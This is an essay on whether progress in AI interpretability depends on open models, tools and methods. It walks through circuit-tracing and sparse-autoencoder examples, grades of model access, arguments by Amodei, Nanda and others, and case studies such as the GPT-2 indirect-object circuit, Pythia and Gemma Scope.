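# Does progress in AI interpretability require open methods and open models?

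## What interpretability researchers need from a model, and what "open" can mean

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. The models are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and compute which token (a word or part of one) is likely to come next. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model until its predictions are good. Engineers do not write the rules it follows, and nobody can tell why it gave a particular answer just by reading the numbers. Many interpretability researchers argue that the field advances only if academics and independents can work on shared models, tools and published techniques. Whether they are right depends first on what researchers do with a model, and on which kinds of openness make that work possible.

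### A worked example

A model's weights are numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one question to the next. When a user types a sentence, the model combines it with the weights, layer by layer, and each layer produces further numbers, called activations, that are specific to that sentence.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model correctly completed it with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a very similar sentence in its training text. Both would produce "Austin", so we can't tell from the output which one happened.

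The activations might, but in raw form they are hard to read. Most neurons (the individual units whose values make up the activations) respond to many unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network to re-express the activations. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of activations *h* at one place in the model and computes

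*z* = *f*(*Ah* + *a*), then *h′* = *Bz* + *b*

where *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are learned numbers and *f* keeps every entry of *z* at zero or above. The list *z* is much longer than *h*, often 32 times longer or more. Training pushes *h′* to match *h* while keeping nearly all of *z* at zero, so that a handful of active entries has to account for the whole. Each entry of *z* is a feature. To learn what a feature stands for, researchers run a large body of text through the model and look at the passages where the feature is most active. If they are all about Texas, the feature gets the label "Texas". The label is a judgement, made by a person or by another language model, and researchers have not agreed on how to grade such judgements.

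A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Lindsey and colleagues drew theirs as a graph whose nodes are features and whose arrows show how strongly one feature raises or lowers another's activation. They used transcoders, which are similar to the autoencoder but predict a layer's output from its input. In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", activated features that make the word "Austin" more likely. The graph also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed the Texas features.

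So far this is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing the model's internal activations. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) did this in *circuit-tracer* with Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model that anyone may download. They found its Texas features, then ran the matching sentence about Oakland and found its California features. In the Dallas sentence, they then multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.303. The same swap had worked on Haiku. *ADAG* (2026) reports a related result for Llama 3.1 8B, a downloadable model from Meta. Altering many of the feature groups hardly changed the answer, but altering the one labelled "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

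The example is cleaner than most. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their graphs describe an imperfect stand-in for the model, which takes as given the attention patterns that govern how information moves between words. Multiplying by −4 and by 10 is also a large change, so it shows that these features can drive the answer, but not how much they do so at their ordinary strength.

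### What a text-only service rules out

A researcher with only a chat window can still ask about Dallas, then about Oakland, reword the question, and ask the model how it arrived at the answer, though the reply may not describe the computation. The remaining steps are impossible. Training an autoencoder to find the Texas feature requires recorded activations, and tracing the answer back to its causes requires gradients, which measure how much an output would change if some internal number changed. A chat service supplies neither. It also doesn't let the researcher turn the Texas feature down and the California feature up.

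Interpretability requires access to a model's internals partly by definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish a narrow technical sense of "mechanistic interpretability", which means discovering causal mechanisms in a model's intermediate computations, from a broad sense, which covers any description of a model's internals. Neither sense includes testing inputs against outputs. A sceptic could reply that careful behavioural experiments also explain things, as they do in psychology, and that interpretability needs access only because researchers have defined it that way.

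Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give the best answer to that reply in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, because they also examine behavioural work. They define a closed model as a system that accepts text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. They conclude that such models, in their current state, are generally unsuitable for interpretability research and for evaluating or comparing models. In their view, closed models cannot support mechanistic work, and can support behavioural explanation "only in principle" because of three problems.

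One problem is that companies change their products, sometimes without notice, and withdraw old ones. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can now repeat the GPT-3.5 half of that study because OpenAI has retired both versions of GPT-3.5. Another problem is that a chat product wraps the language model in hidden instructions, filters, web search and other software, so an outsider cannot tell which part produced a given behaviour. The last is missing information. If Gemma had been closed, a user would have seen the word "Austin" but not the probabilities the model gave to "Austin" (0.441) and "Texas" (0.041). Some services report probabilities for the text they return, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none today that reports them for words the researcher chooses.

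They allow exceptions. A single observation of a closed model can prove that some system has a capability or can cause a particular harm. A closed model may also generate candidate solutions, such as mathematical proofs, that someone then checks independently, or serve as a rough upper baseline for more open models. Anyone studying how people respond to AI products should study the products people use.

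The finding applies only to services as companies now sell them. If a provider kept old versions available and let researchers query the bare language model with full probabilities, that would answer much of the behavioural objection but not the mechanistic one. The finding also applies only to researchers without internal access, since whether a model is closed depends on who is studying it. Claude 3.5 Haiku is closed to the public, but Lindsey and colleagues could find the Dallas circuit in it because they work at Anthropic.

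### Grades of openness

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven. Several of these levels matter more to businesses than to interpretability researchers, so four are enough here.

| Grade | What the researcher gets | Questions it permits |
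|---|---|---|
| Text access | Replies to typed input, sometimes with a few probabilities | Can the system do this at all? How do people react to it? |
| Hosted access to internals | Experiments on activations, run on someone else's servers | Which features and circuits produce this answer? Does changing them change it? |
| Open weights | A copy of the weights, to run and alter at will | The same, with any method, on a model that stays fixed; also, what does further training do to it? |
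| Full openness | Weights, training data and training code, often with checkpoints | Where did this feature come from, and when in training did it appear? |

Here, "hosted access" means being able to run experiments on a model's internals, though Solaiman uses the phrase for a chat window or similar interface. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call the fullest form "de facto white-box" access, where researchers can run any process on the system but cannot copy its parameters. They judge mechanistic interpretability possible with this access, and the Dallas experiment supports their view because none of its steps requires a copy of the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, already offers such access to the internals of downloadable models.

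Research on a hosted model depends largely on the access the host allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places limited access to inner activations in a middle, "grey-box" level and reserves full activations and gradients for "white-box" access. A researcher who could read activations but not alter them might well find the Texas feature, but could not make the swap to California that provides the evidence that the feature matters.

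With open weights, researchers have a copy that no company can update or withdraw, and they can try methods that no host has thought to support. But Michaelov and colleagues say open weights are only "sometimes" enough for mechanistic work. A researcher can find a Texas feature in the weights of Gemma-2 2B, but can't tell from the weights which training texts put it there or whether a second training run would have produced it again. To answer such questions, researchers need the training data and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training), and ideally several runs that differ only in their random starting point. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, counts Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM among the model families released with weights, data and code. NVIDIA has released much of the data for its Nemotron models, but not all of it.

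Casper and colleagues treat documentation, source code and training data as a separate kind of access, which they call "outside-the-box", so the grades do not quite form a single scale. In their scheme, a person with all of a model's weights still cannot evaluate its training data, and an auditor might read that data without having access to the weights.

### What is released, and to whom

The word "open" tends to cover both what a developer releases and who may have it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard for AI developers, credits a company with giving outsiders full access to a model if it releases the weights, even if it bars some recipients, for instance by geography, as long as it is transparent about the restriction. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) uses the term "non-gated downloadable" to make clear that anyone may download the files.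 What is released and who may have it can vary independently, since a laboratory could give its weights to only ten vetted universities, or let anyone run experiments on internals that never leave its servers.

The kind of access a developer offers affects whether it can later limit who has it. A host can refuse an applicant or close an account. Bengio and colleagues stress that public weights cannot be recalled, because anyone with a copy can pass it on. A developer can therefore start with a few recipients and add more later, but cannot undo a release to everyone.

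Licences complicate the question of whom a model is open to. The open-source software movement's definition forbids discrimination against people or fields of use, a requirement many open-weight licences would not meet. Lambert notes that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires a separate agreement from firms that sell access to it above a revenue threshold, and that the terms for Google's first three Gemma generations, which include the model in the Dallas experiment, let Google restrict use remotely. Courts have tested few of these terms, and they probably matter little to a doctoral student with a downloaded copy.

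Money matters more. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between whether a component is available and whether people can use it in practice. They calculated that, at early 2025 prices, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least eight specialised chips and $200,000, not counting servers. Hanna and colleagues' circuit software runs Gemma-2 2B on the free tier of Google Colab, a cloud service. Anyone can download the weights of both models, but a student without a grant can afford to run only Gemma-2 2B.

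### Open methods and closed models

A company can release a method without releasing the model it was demonstrated on. Anthropic published its circuit-tracing technique in March 2025, with Haiku as the main case. Two months later it released code for the technique but kept Haiku's weights private. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) reports that researchers had already used it on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, both open-weight models from other companies. Hanna and colleagues, who wrote the library, also supplied trained transcoders for several open models, so newcomers don't have to pay to train their own.

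With this combination, outsiders can check that the technique works, improve it, and apply it to questions that Anthropic never asked, but they cannot repeat the original experiment. The results on Gemma and Llama make it more believable that Haiku reaches Austin by way of Texas, since three models from three companies show related behaviour under similar interventions, but they don't test Haiku directly. Someone who suspected a mistake in the Haiku study would need access to Haiku's activations, which publishing the method does not provide.

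## The argument, premise by premise

Anthropic published a method without releasing its model. Many people who want interpretability to succeed think outsiders need more than the method. They give broadly the same reason, which is that the field is too small and can't grow unless people outside a few companies have something to work on. The argument has four premises.

1. What limits progress in interpretability is the number of researchers and the variety of things they try.
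2. Enough researchers can come only from outside the frontier laboratories, the handful of companies that train the most capable models.
3. Outsiders can contribute only if they have models whose internals they can reach, and published methods for studying them.
4. What they learn from those models carries over to the models that matter, meaning the most capable ones and the ones most people use.

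The conclusion is that interpretability will not progress as it should unless many outsiders have such models and methods. Some advocates go further and hold that these must be open to anyone, anywhere.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If more people would make little difference, there is no reason to recruit them. If the laboratories could hire everyone the field needs, they could keep their models and methods private. If outsiders could do the work through a chat window, nobody would have to release anything. And if small public models differ from Claude or GPT in important ways, a thriving outside field might spend years producing explanations that don't apply to Claude or GPT.

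The premise about access is the best supported, at least for mechanistic work. But hosted access to internals would meet that need, so the premise doesn't by itself justify requiring weights that anyone can download.

### Numbers, variety and use

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of AI models. He thinks interpretability is more likely to win if the whole scientific community works on it. He says the field is a natural fit for academics and independent researchers because it resembles basic science and many parts of it don't require huge computing resources. Some of them already work on it, he writes, "but we need many more". He especially wants neuroscientists to join, since they can collect data from an artificial network much more easily than from a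 brain.

Amodei says little about why more people would speed up progress. They wouldn't if each step depended on the one before, because most newcomers would have to wait. Neel Nanda, who later joined Google DeepMind, had given a reason two years earlier, when Hobbhahn and Chan asked several researchers whether the field should publish, given that its findings might also help companies build stronger models. In his reply, which appears in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Nanda said he wanted "a large and thriving field". He thought interpretability was crucial to making AI safe and that researchers were not yet good at it. He also thought the problem was very hard but had "lots of surface area", so people could start in many places at once.

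He accepted that a field of that size would need academics and others from outside the AI safety community, some of them excited about making models more capable, so he thought "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard. He wanted researchers to publish good work and make it easy to build on. He made an exception for results that would directly help someone improve a model without adding to anyone's understanding of it, though he thought most such projects weren't worth doing in the first place.

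1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer quoted by a commenter in the same discussion, argued that secrecy harms interpretability because the field produces software as well as theory, and software gets better because people use it. People underestimate this harm, 1a3orn thought, when they see interpretability as a theoretical subject that one big insight might solve, which a small group could work on in secret without great loss. 1a3orn's example was PyTorch, the free library in which researchers write most neural networks. Thousands of people improved it and its predecessors by complaining, adding an option or correcting a line of documentation. 1a3orn thought an interpretability package available to every PyTorch user would improve the same way. 1a3orn expected this to make AI more capable too, but preferred a world in which capabilities arrived six months earlier and everyone could look inside their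 models.

1a3orn admitted that the insight picture and the tool picture must both be partly right. The balance between them matters a good deal here. Sparse autoencoders began as an idea borrowed from signal processing, which a few people could have come up with in private. Getting them to run on a dozen different models, with readable displays and few bugs, benefits from many contributors.

Amodei has questioned the comparison with software. According to The Decoder, he said in 2025 that the benefit of many people adding to one another's work does not apply to AI models "in the same way", because people can see the weights of an open model without understanding what happens inside. That is plausible for building models, since people don't correct a model's wrong answer by editing one line, as they might fix a bug in software. It fits interpretability tools less well, because people do build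 on one another's tools as they do with other software. When Anthropic released its circuit-tracing library, the graphs for Gemma relied on transcoders from a Google DeepMind project, and users explored the graphs through an interface built by a third organisation, Neuronpedia.

Neuronpedia is a free website for browsing a model's features and changing their strength. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, its founder, Johnny Lin (2025), describes first-hand how his team ran short of engineering time. Each collaboration with a researcher added a function that everyone could use, but the team's limited time restricted how many collaborations it could take on. He published the code so that researchers could write the technical parts themselves and merge them into the shared site. This is good evidence of a bottleneck at one platform, but weaker evidence of one across the field.

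Lin also describes a small experiment with large numbers of contributors. An early version of Neuronpedia was a game in which players explained what individual neurons in GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, responded to. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin still shut the game down in 2024 because it addressed only part of one research question, and he decided that the platform could do something more useful.

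Since then labour has become much cheaper. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, write that starting a research project often takes a few dollars and a well-written prompt to an AI model. Chanin has had Claude try to improve sparse autoencoders on its own, against a benchmark with known answers. If AI agents can run the experiments, the first premise depends less on the number of researchers and more on their variety. Lin and colleagues give an example of what variety can add. Michael Kenney, who has a background in the physical sciences and machine learning, took a technique that systems biologists use to find recurring wiring patterns in networks and applied it to circuit graphs. They think automated researchers are unlikely to try such borrowings "for now". This is a single example from people who run a platform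 for outsiders, and although it shows that an outsider had a new idea, it doesn't show whether the idea produced useful results.

### Inside or outside the laboratories

The sources more often call for more researchers than claim that enough of them can come only from outside the AI companies. Amodei doesn't quite make that claim. In the passage where he asks academics and independent researchers to work on interpretability, he also urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it and advertises jobs on Anthropic's team. Most of the milestones in his short history of the field come from groups that his co-founder Chris Olah worked with at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei warns that his experience at those companies colours his account, and he credits others with arriving at sparse autoencoders in parallel. Still, a reader could conclude from his history that a few well-funded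 teams had made good progress.

The better argument for the premise concerns the supply of researchers. Companies hire people who can already do the work, and someone must have taught those people or given them a first project. Hobbhahn and Chan observe that publishing is the most obvious way for unestablished people to get noticed by organisations, and that academic careers depend on it. They add that interpretability papers at mainstream conferences attract people who would otherwise not know the field exists. If so, even the laboratories' own teams depend partly on the field outside them, which makes the premise more plausible than a count of important papers would suggest.

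Cheap AI labour could have the opposite effect. A laboratory with plenty of chips and its own strongest models can run many automated experiments without hiring anyone, while a university must pay for each one. If automated experiments become the normal way to do interpretability, the laboratories' share of the field's capacity could grow even as it becomes easier for everyone else to get started.

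Academic culture, as well as closed models, may help explain why outsiders are scarce. In a footnote, Amodei complains of "substantial cultural resistance" to mechanistic interpretability in academia and mentions reports that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected a very popular workshop on seemingly pretextual grounds. If he is right, releasing more weights would not by itself bring in academics whose colleagues don't regard the subject as proper research.

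### Helping and being required

The claim that openness helps progress in interpretability is easily confused with the claim that progress requires it. Openness helps if it makes progress faster or more likely, but it is required only if progress would otherwise stop or come too late to be useful.

People in the field mostly claim only that openness helps. Amodei writes of greater chances and Lin of accelerating research. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released a large set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models because the high cost of training such autoencoders limits research outside industry. They hoped to make ambitious work "easier for the community", though a university with the money could have trained its own.

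Ai2, the nonprofit that makes the fully open OLMo models, goes further in places. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) says the ability to understand AI shouldn't be "locked up in a few hands" and lists studies for which it says a fully open model was essential. In one, researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and intermediate checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) comes from an academic group that works on AI systems that search for information. The group wants to connect what a model does to the text it learned from, and says such experiments are impossible with proprietary models and even with open-weight ones. It also calls training the next generation of researchers a cornerstone of the academic mission.

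These claims are convincing about a particular outsider's study, but they don't show that the field requires openness, because people inside a company already have the data. In May 2026 Anthropic described natural language autoencoders, a technique that trains Claude to explain its own activations in words. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 would sometimes answer English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's researchers used the technique to help find the training data responsible. That is the kind of link between data and behaviour that the *Project Greenhouse* group wants to study, and Anthropic's staff found it in a closed model. (They then released the code, and Neuronpedia hosts versions for several open models.) The research required access, but whether it required openness depends on whether too few people already have that access, which is a question for the second premise.

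Something that helps research go faster can become necessary when there is a deadline. In April 2025 Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way of diagnosing even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are right, the normal pace is too slow, and anything that speeds the field up by several years becomes necessary. Applying this argument to openness requires knowing roughly how much time openness saves, and Amodei, Lin and Ai2 don't give a figure.

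### Replication and outside scrutiny

Some arguments for openness don't depend on the size of the field. One is that scientists must be able to repeat each other's experiments, which they can't do once a company has retired the model. Even when the weights are open, Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to keep a copy of the model, record when and where they downloaded it, and report the hardware and software they used, since all of these can affect the results. An archive open only to qualified checkers would largely meet this need, but it would do little for a student looking for a first project.

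Another is that outsiders should be able to check what companies sell. A large group of companies made this case in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026). They argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while open weights let a broad community examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. EleutherAI and Goodfire, which both do interpretability research, signed the letter, but it never mentions interpretability or a shortage of people to do it. Most of it is about competition, cost and American leadership.

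Scrutiny also has different requirements from field-building. An auditor has to examine the actual product and be independent of its maker, so even a thorough study of Gemma can't substitute for an audit of Claude, however many people take part. Gemma is still suitable for training researchers if what they learn carries over to other models. A few well-funded auditors with deep access might provide enough scrutiny without making the field any larger.

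In one short statement, Ai2 defends openness on the grounds of trust in developers' claims, reproducible results, American scientific leadership, and participation. Only the point about participation belongs to the argument here. Ai2's staff write that without open models, data and code, experiments become harder and "fewer research teams can contribute". Someone can accept that while doubting that openness makes AI products safer, or the other way round.

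### From many people to everyone

The further step moves from needing enough outsiders, which is all the four premises require, to needing all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the field needs 5,000 researchers and that 20,000 suitable people live in countries a developer is willing to serve. The developer gives those 20,000 its methods and access to its models' internals, and refuses everyone else. The field then has the outsiders it needs. The further step does not follow, because all four premises can be true in this case even though neither the methods nor the models are open to everyone.

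To reach that conclusion, an advocate needs a fifth premise, that any restriction strict enough to keep somebody out would also leave the field short of people or ideas. One reasonable ground for believing this is that it may be impossible to pick the useful people in advance. Hobbhahn and Chan note that newcomers and the less well connected often can't see documents that circulate in small groups. Lin and colleagues describe one such newcomer, Zach Goldfine, who built a tool for replicating published interpretability studies while he was still taking a training course. He used it to produce a draft replication, on six open models, of an Anthropic paper. A vetting committee might well have turned him down. An excluded country might also supply a large share of the field's work, or the paperwork might put off people who would have passed. These are claims about how particular restrictions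 would work in practice, which the four premises don't cover.

Hobbhahn and Chan also warn that nobody can take a finding back once it is on the internet. This is a reason to expect some restrictions to fail, but it doesn't show that successful restrictions would harm interpretability.

1a3orn's argument comes closest to requiring openness to everyone, but even it needs only thousands of users, and PyTorch would probably have become a good library with half as many. It is also consistent to want a large field and reject openness to all, though the arrangement may be unworkable. Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, calls interpretability some of the best research that many people can approach incrementally. In his reply to Hobbhahn and Chan, he favoured a large community that shares its results freely among its members and withholds them from everyone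 else.

Neuronpedia's staff, by contrast, offer tools "for absolutely everyone, for free". Decode, which runs the site, puts its code and data under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse them for almost any purpose. Its mission statement gives reasons for accelerating interpretability but none for including everyone, and perhaps it doesn't need any. An extra user of a free download costs little and may contribute something, while checking who people are takes work. These are sensible reasons to make openness to all the default. However, they support the claim that openness helps, not that progress requires it, and they would be outweighed if including some recipients did enough harm.

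### Amodei on researchers and chips

Amodei calls for many more researchers and, in the same essay, asks governments to keep advanced chips from China. He had long supported export controls because he wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies in AI, but here he also argues that controls could allow more time for interpretability research. If the United States and its allies have a clear lead as they approach very powerful AI, they can use part of it to wait until interpretability is better developed and still finish first. He believes well-enforced controls could provide a lead of one or two years. Without them, he expects the United States and China to reach very powerful AI at about the same time, and he thinks neither will slow down.

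The two positions are consistent, because the controls apply to chips and the invitation to researchers concerns people, papers and tools. A student in Shanghai who wants to study Gemma-2 2B does not need the kind of chip used to train frontier models, and Amodei himself says that much of the field can do without huge computing resources. Both proposals would help interpretability be ready in time, since more researchers would speed up the work and a lead would leave more time for it. By Amodei's own figures, he could use both. If very powerful AI came at the end of 2027 and the United States then used up a two-year lead, interpretability would have until the end of 2029, a few months short of the earliest date in his bet, the spring of 2030.

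Amodei and Anthropic have kept to this division since. A month after the essay, Anthropic cited it when releasing its circuit-tracing tools "so that anyone can build on our research". Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei regards such work as a public good, though he called the debate over open-source AI a "red herring". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) advocates a lead of 12 to 24 months over China through tighter chip controls and action against distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. It also supports talks on AI safety with Chinese experts. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" valuable to researchers, among others. He still opposed selling China powerful chips. He never argues that interpretability requires open weights, and he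 disputes the July letter's assertion that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

Amodei's support for chip controls is still in some tension with his call for more researchers. The "whole scientific community" includes China's scientists, and a shortage of chips makes their larger experiments more expensive. He is in effect giving up some interpretability research in exchange for time. That is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to slow down, and in a footnote he says he is "quite skeptical" that any slowdown is possible, even among companies in democratic countries. He thinks truly compelling evidence of danger might make one "just barely possible". Interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence, so the pause that would give it time to mature may depend on it having already produced its most important result. This weakens his case that chip controls would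 help the field, but it doesn't make that case incompatible with his call for more researchers.

Publishing interpretability work would conflict with the controls if it did much to help rival companies build stronger models, because Anthropic's papers and tools would then reduce the lead it wants the controls to protect. Amodei does not discuss this possibility in the essay.

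## What shared models, tools and published methods let outsiders do

According to the third premise, outsiders can contribute only if they have access to models' internals and to published methods for studying them. One way to test this is to examine what people needed for their past work on public models. Someone paid to make each model and tool they used, often spending far more than a university could have. In several cases, a less open arrangement would have produced the same result.

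### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019. The smallest version has 124 million weights and runs on an ordinary laptop. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this version in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which was, to their knowledge, the largest end-to-end attempt yet to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had no part in training GPT-2.

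Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Their main measure was the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities, and the logit difference in this example is Mary's score minus John's. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

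They looked for the cause among the model's attention heads, the components that move information from earlier words to later ones. At each word, a head computes how much weight to give every earlier word and copies information over in that proportion. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each of twelve layers. To find the ones that mattered, Wang and colleagues devised a test they called path patching:

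1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the activations.
2. Run it on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name is the right answer.
3. Run the original again, but give one head the output it had in the second run, and let that change travel only along a chosen route, for instance straight to the model's final scores.
4. See how far the logit difference falls. A large fall means that this head, by this route, was supplying information the model needed to choose Mary.

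Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They found three heads in the later layers that had a large direct effect in favour of the right name, and called them Name Mover Heads. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to Mary. In a separate test, each copied the name it attended to in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lowered the score of the name they attended to, perhaps because making the model less confident reduces its loss when it is wrong.

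Next they asked why the Name Movers attend to Mary rather than John. They patched every head again, this time along the paths that determine where the Name Movers attend, and found four heads that reduce their attention to John. These S-Inhibition Heads (S for "subject") attend mostly to the second "John" and pass on two signals, the name's identity and the position where it first appeared. The position signal has the larger effect. Another round of patching led to heads that detect the repetition. The whole circuit therefore finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

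As a check, the researchers switched off all three Name Movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally did little, or did something else, took over their function. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, for a total of 26 heads in seven classes. They suspected the backups come from dropout, a training technique that disables parts of a network at random, but did not test this.

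Their explanation has gaps, some of which they measured. With every other head held at its average output, the 26 heads reproduced 87% of the logit difference. A complete circuit should also still behave like the full model when the same heads are removed from both. Theirs did when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's logit difference diverge from the model's by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original 3.56. Something outside the circuit was therefore contributing. A simpler circuit, without the backups or the two opposing heads, came closer to the full model's score than theirs did, but its incompleteness was easier to show. A circuit can match a model's output well and still leave out much of what the model does.

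Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model works by discarding repeated names, repeating Mary should confuse it. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while with an extra mention of John it was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit. They also did not explain most of the model's other main component, the layers of neurons between the attention layers. A first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, suggested a messier mechanism, in which some of the heads that directly affected the answer attended to neither name.

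The circuit is now so well known that it is no longer a reliable test of whether an AI agent can discover circuits, since the agent may remember it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and its main classes of heads, and even identifies particular heads by number, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

People still use it for other purposes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) uses the same task because the answer is a single word, the model gets some sentences wrong, and there is a published mechanism to compare with. (It reports 79.7% accuracy for the model, probably because it counts an answer as right only if the model ranks Mary above every other word, not just above John.) A seven-year-old model that nobody would use as a product still serves as a common reference, partly because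 it doesn't change. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise social scientists to start with small, open models if they want others to replicate their findings.

### Pythia and questions about training

OpenAI published only the finished GPT-2, so nobody outside the company can find out when the heads that detect repeated names appeared during training, or which texts produced them. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of models built for questions of that kind, mostly by the research group EleutherAI. The set has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version with near-duplicates removed, and saved 154 checkpoints of every model. Models trained on the same version received the same text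 in the same order, and an accompanying tool lists exactly what was in each batch.

A researcher might suspect that a model learned to detect repeated names from legal contracts, which keep repeating the names of the parties. With only the final weights, they could locate the attention heads that do this but learn nothing about their origin. With the checkpoints, they could test for the heads at each stage and find the interval in which they formed, usually about two billion tokens. Because the order of the data is known, they could read the text from that interval and count the contracts in it. They could then go back to the checkpoint before the heads formed and resume training on the same text in the same order, minus the contracts. If the heads still formed at the same point in training, the contracts were not the cause. Researchers can also compare models of different sizes at any given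 step, because all of them have read the same text by then.

Biderman and colleagues ran an experiment of this type on gender stereotypes. They repeated the last 7% of training for four of the models, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. The retrained models were less likely to match occupations with the stereotypical pronoun, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. The models' general language ability hardly declined. Comparing two models trained on different collections of text would not have shown whether the pronouns or some other difference caused the change.

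Another experiment tested whether models memorise text better if it appears late in training, as several team members expected. The researchers gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training passage and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages were spread evenly through training, so a developer can't protect sensitive text by placing it early or late. A third experiment compared accuracy on multiplication problems involving common and rare numbers, with four solved examples in the prompt. In the 12-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 13.2 points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth early in training, and 75.6 points higher at the end. In a model with 160 million parameters, the final gap was only 8.6 points.

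None of these experiments involved examining activations, so by the definitions Saphra and Wiegreffe use, they are studies of training and behaviour, not interpretability. The same checkpoints and data also allow interpretability work, such as the experiment on repeated names. The team chose one detail of the models' design with such work in mind, because earlier research suggested it would make the models easier to interpret.

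Training the Pythia models, which come in eight sizes, took 544,280 hours on A100s, the standard Nvidia AI chip of the time. That total includes training everything twice, because the team found small inconsistencies between the models after an early release. The team did not train copies that differ only in their random starting point, which would show whether a finding was an accident of one run. Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 such repeats would cost about $10 million, or roughly $400,000 for each repeat of all eight sizes. At that rate, the hours they did use were worth about $1.6 million. Stability AI, a company that makes image generators, provided the computing power, and anyone can now download the models for free.

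### Gemma Scope and its successor

Pythia supplied models, but research with sparse autoencoders also requires trained autoencoders. Following a computation through a whole model requires them for every layer, and before 2024 most work on modern models covered a single layer. Some of the most ambitious work also used proprietary models, so outsiders couldn't build on it directly.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in summer 2024, covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. It contains more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. To train them, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. Google DeepMind put this at about 15% of the computing power used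 to train Gemma 2 9B.

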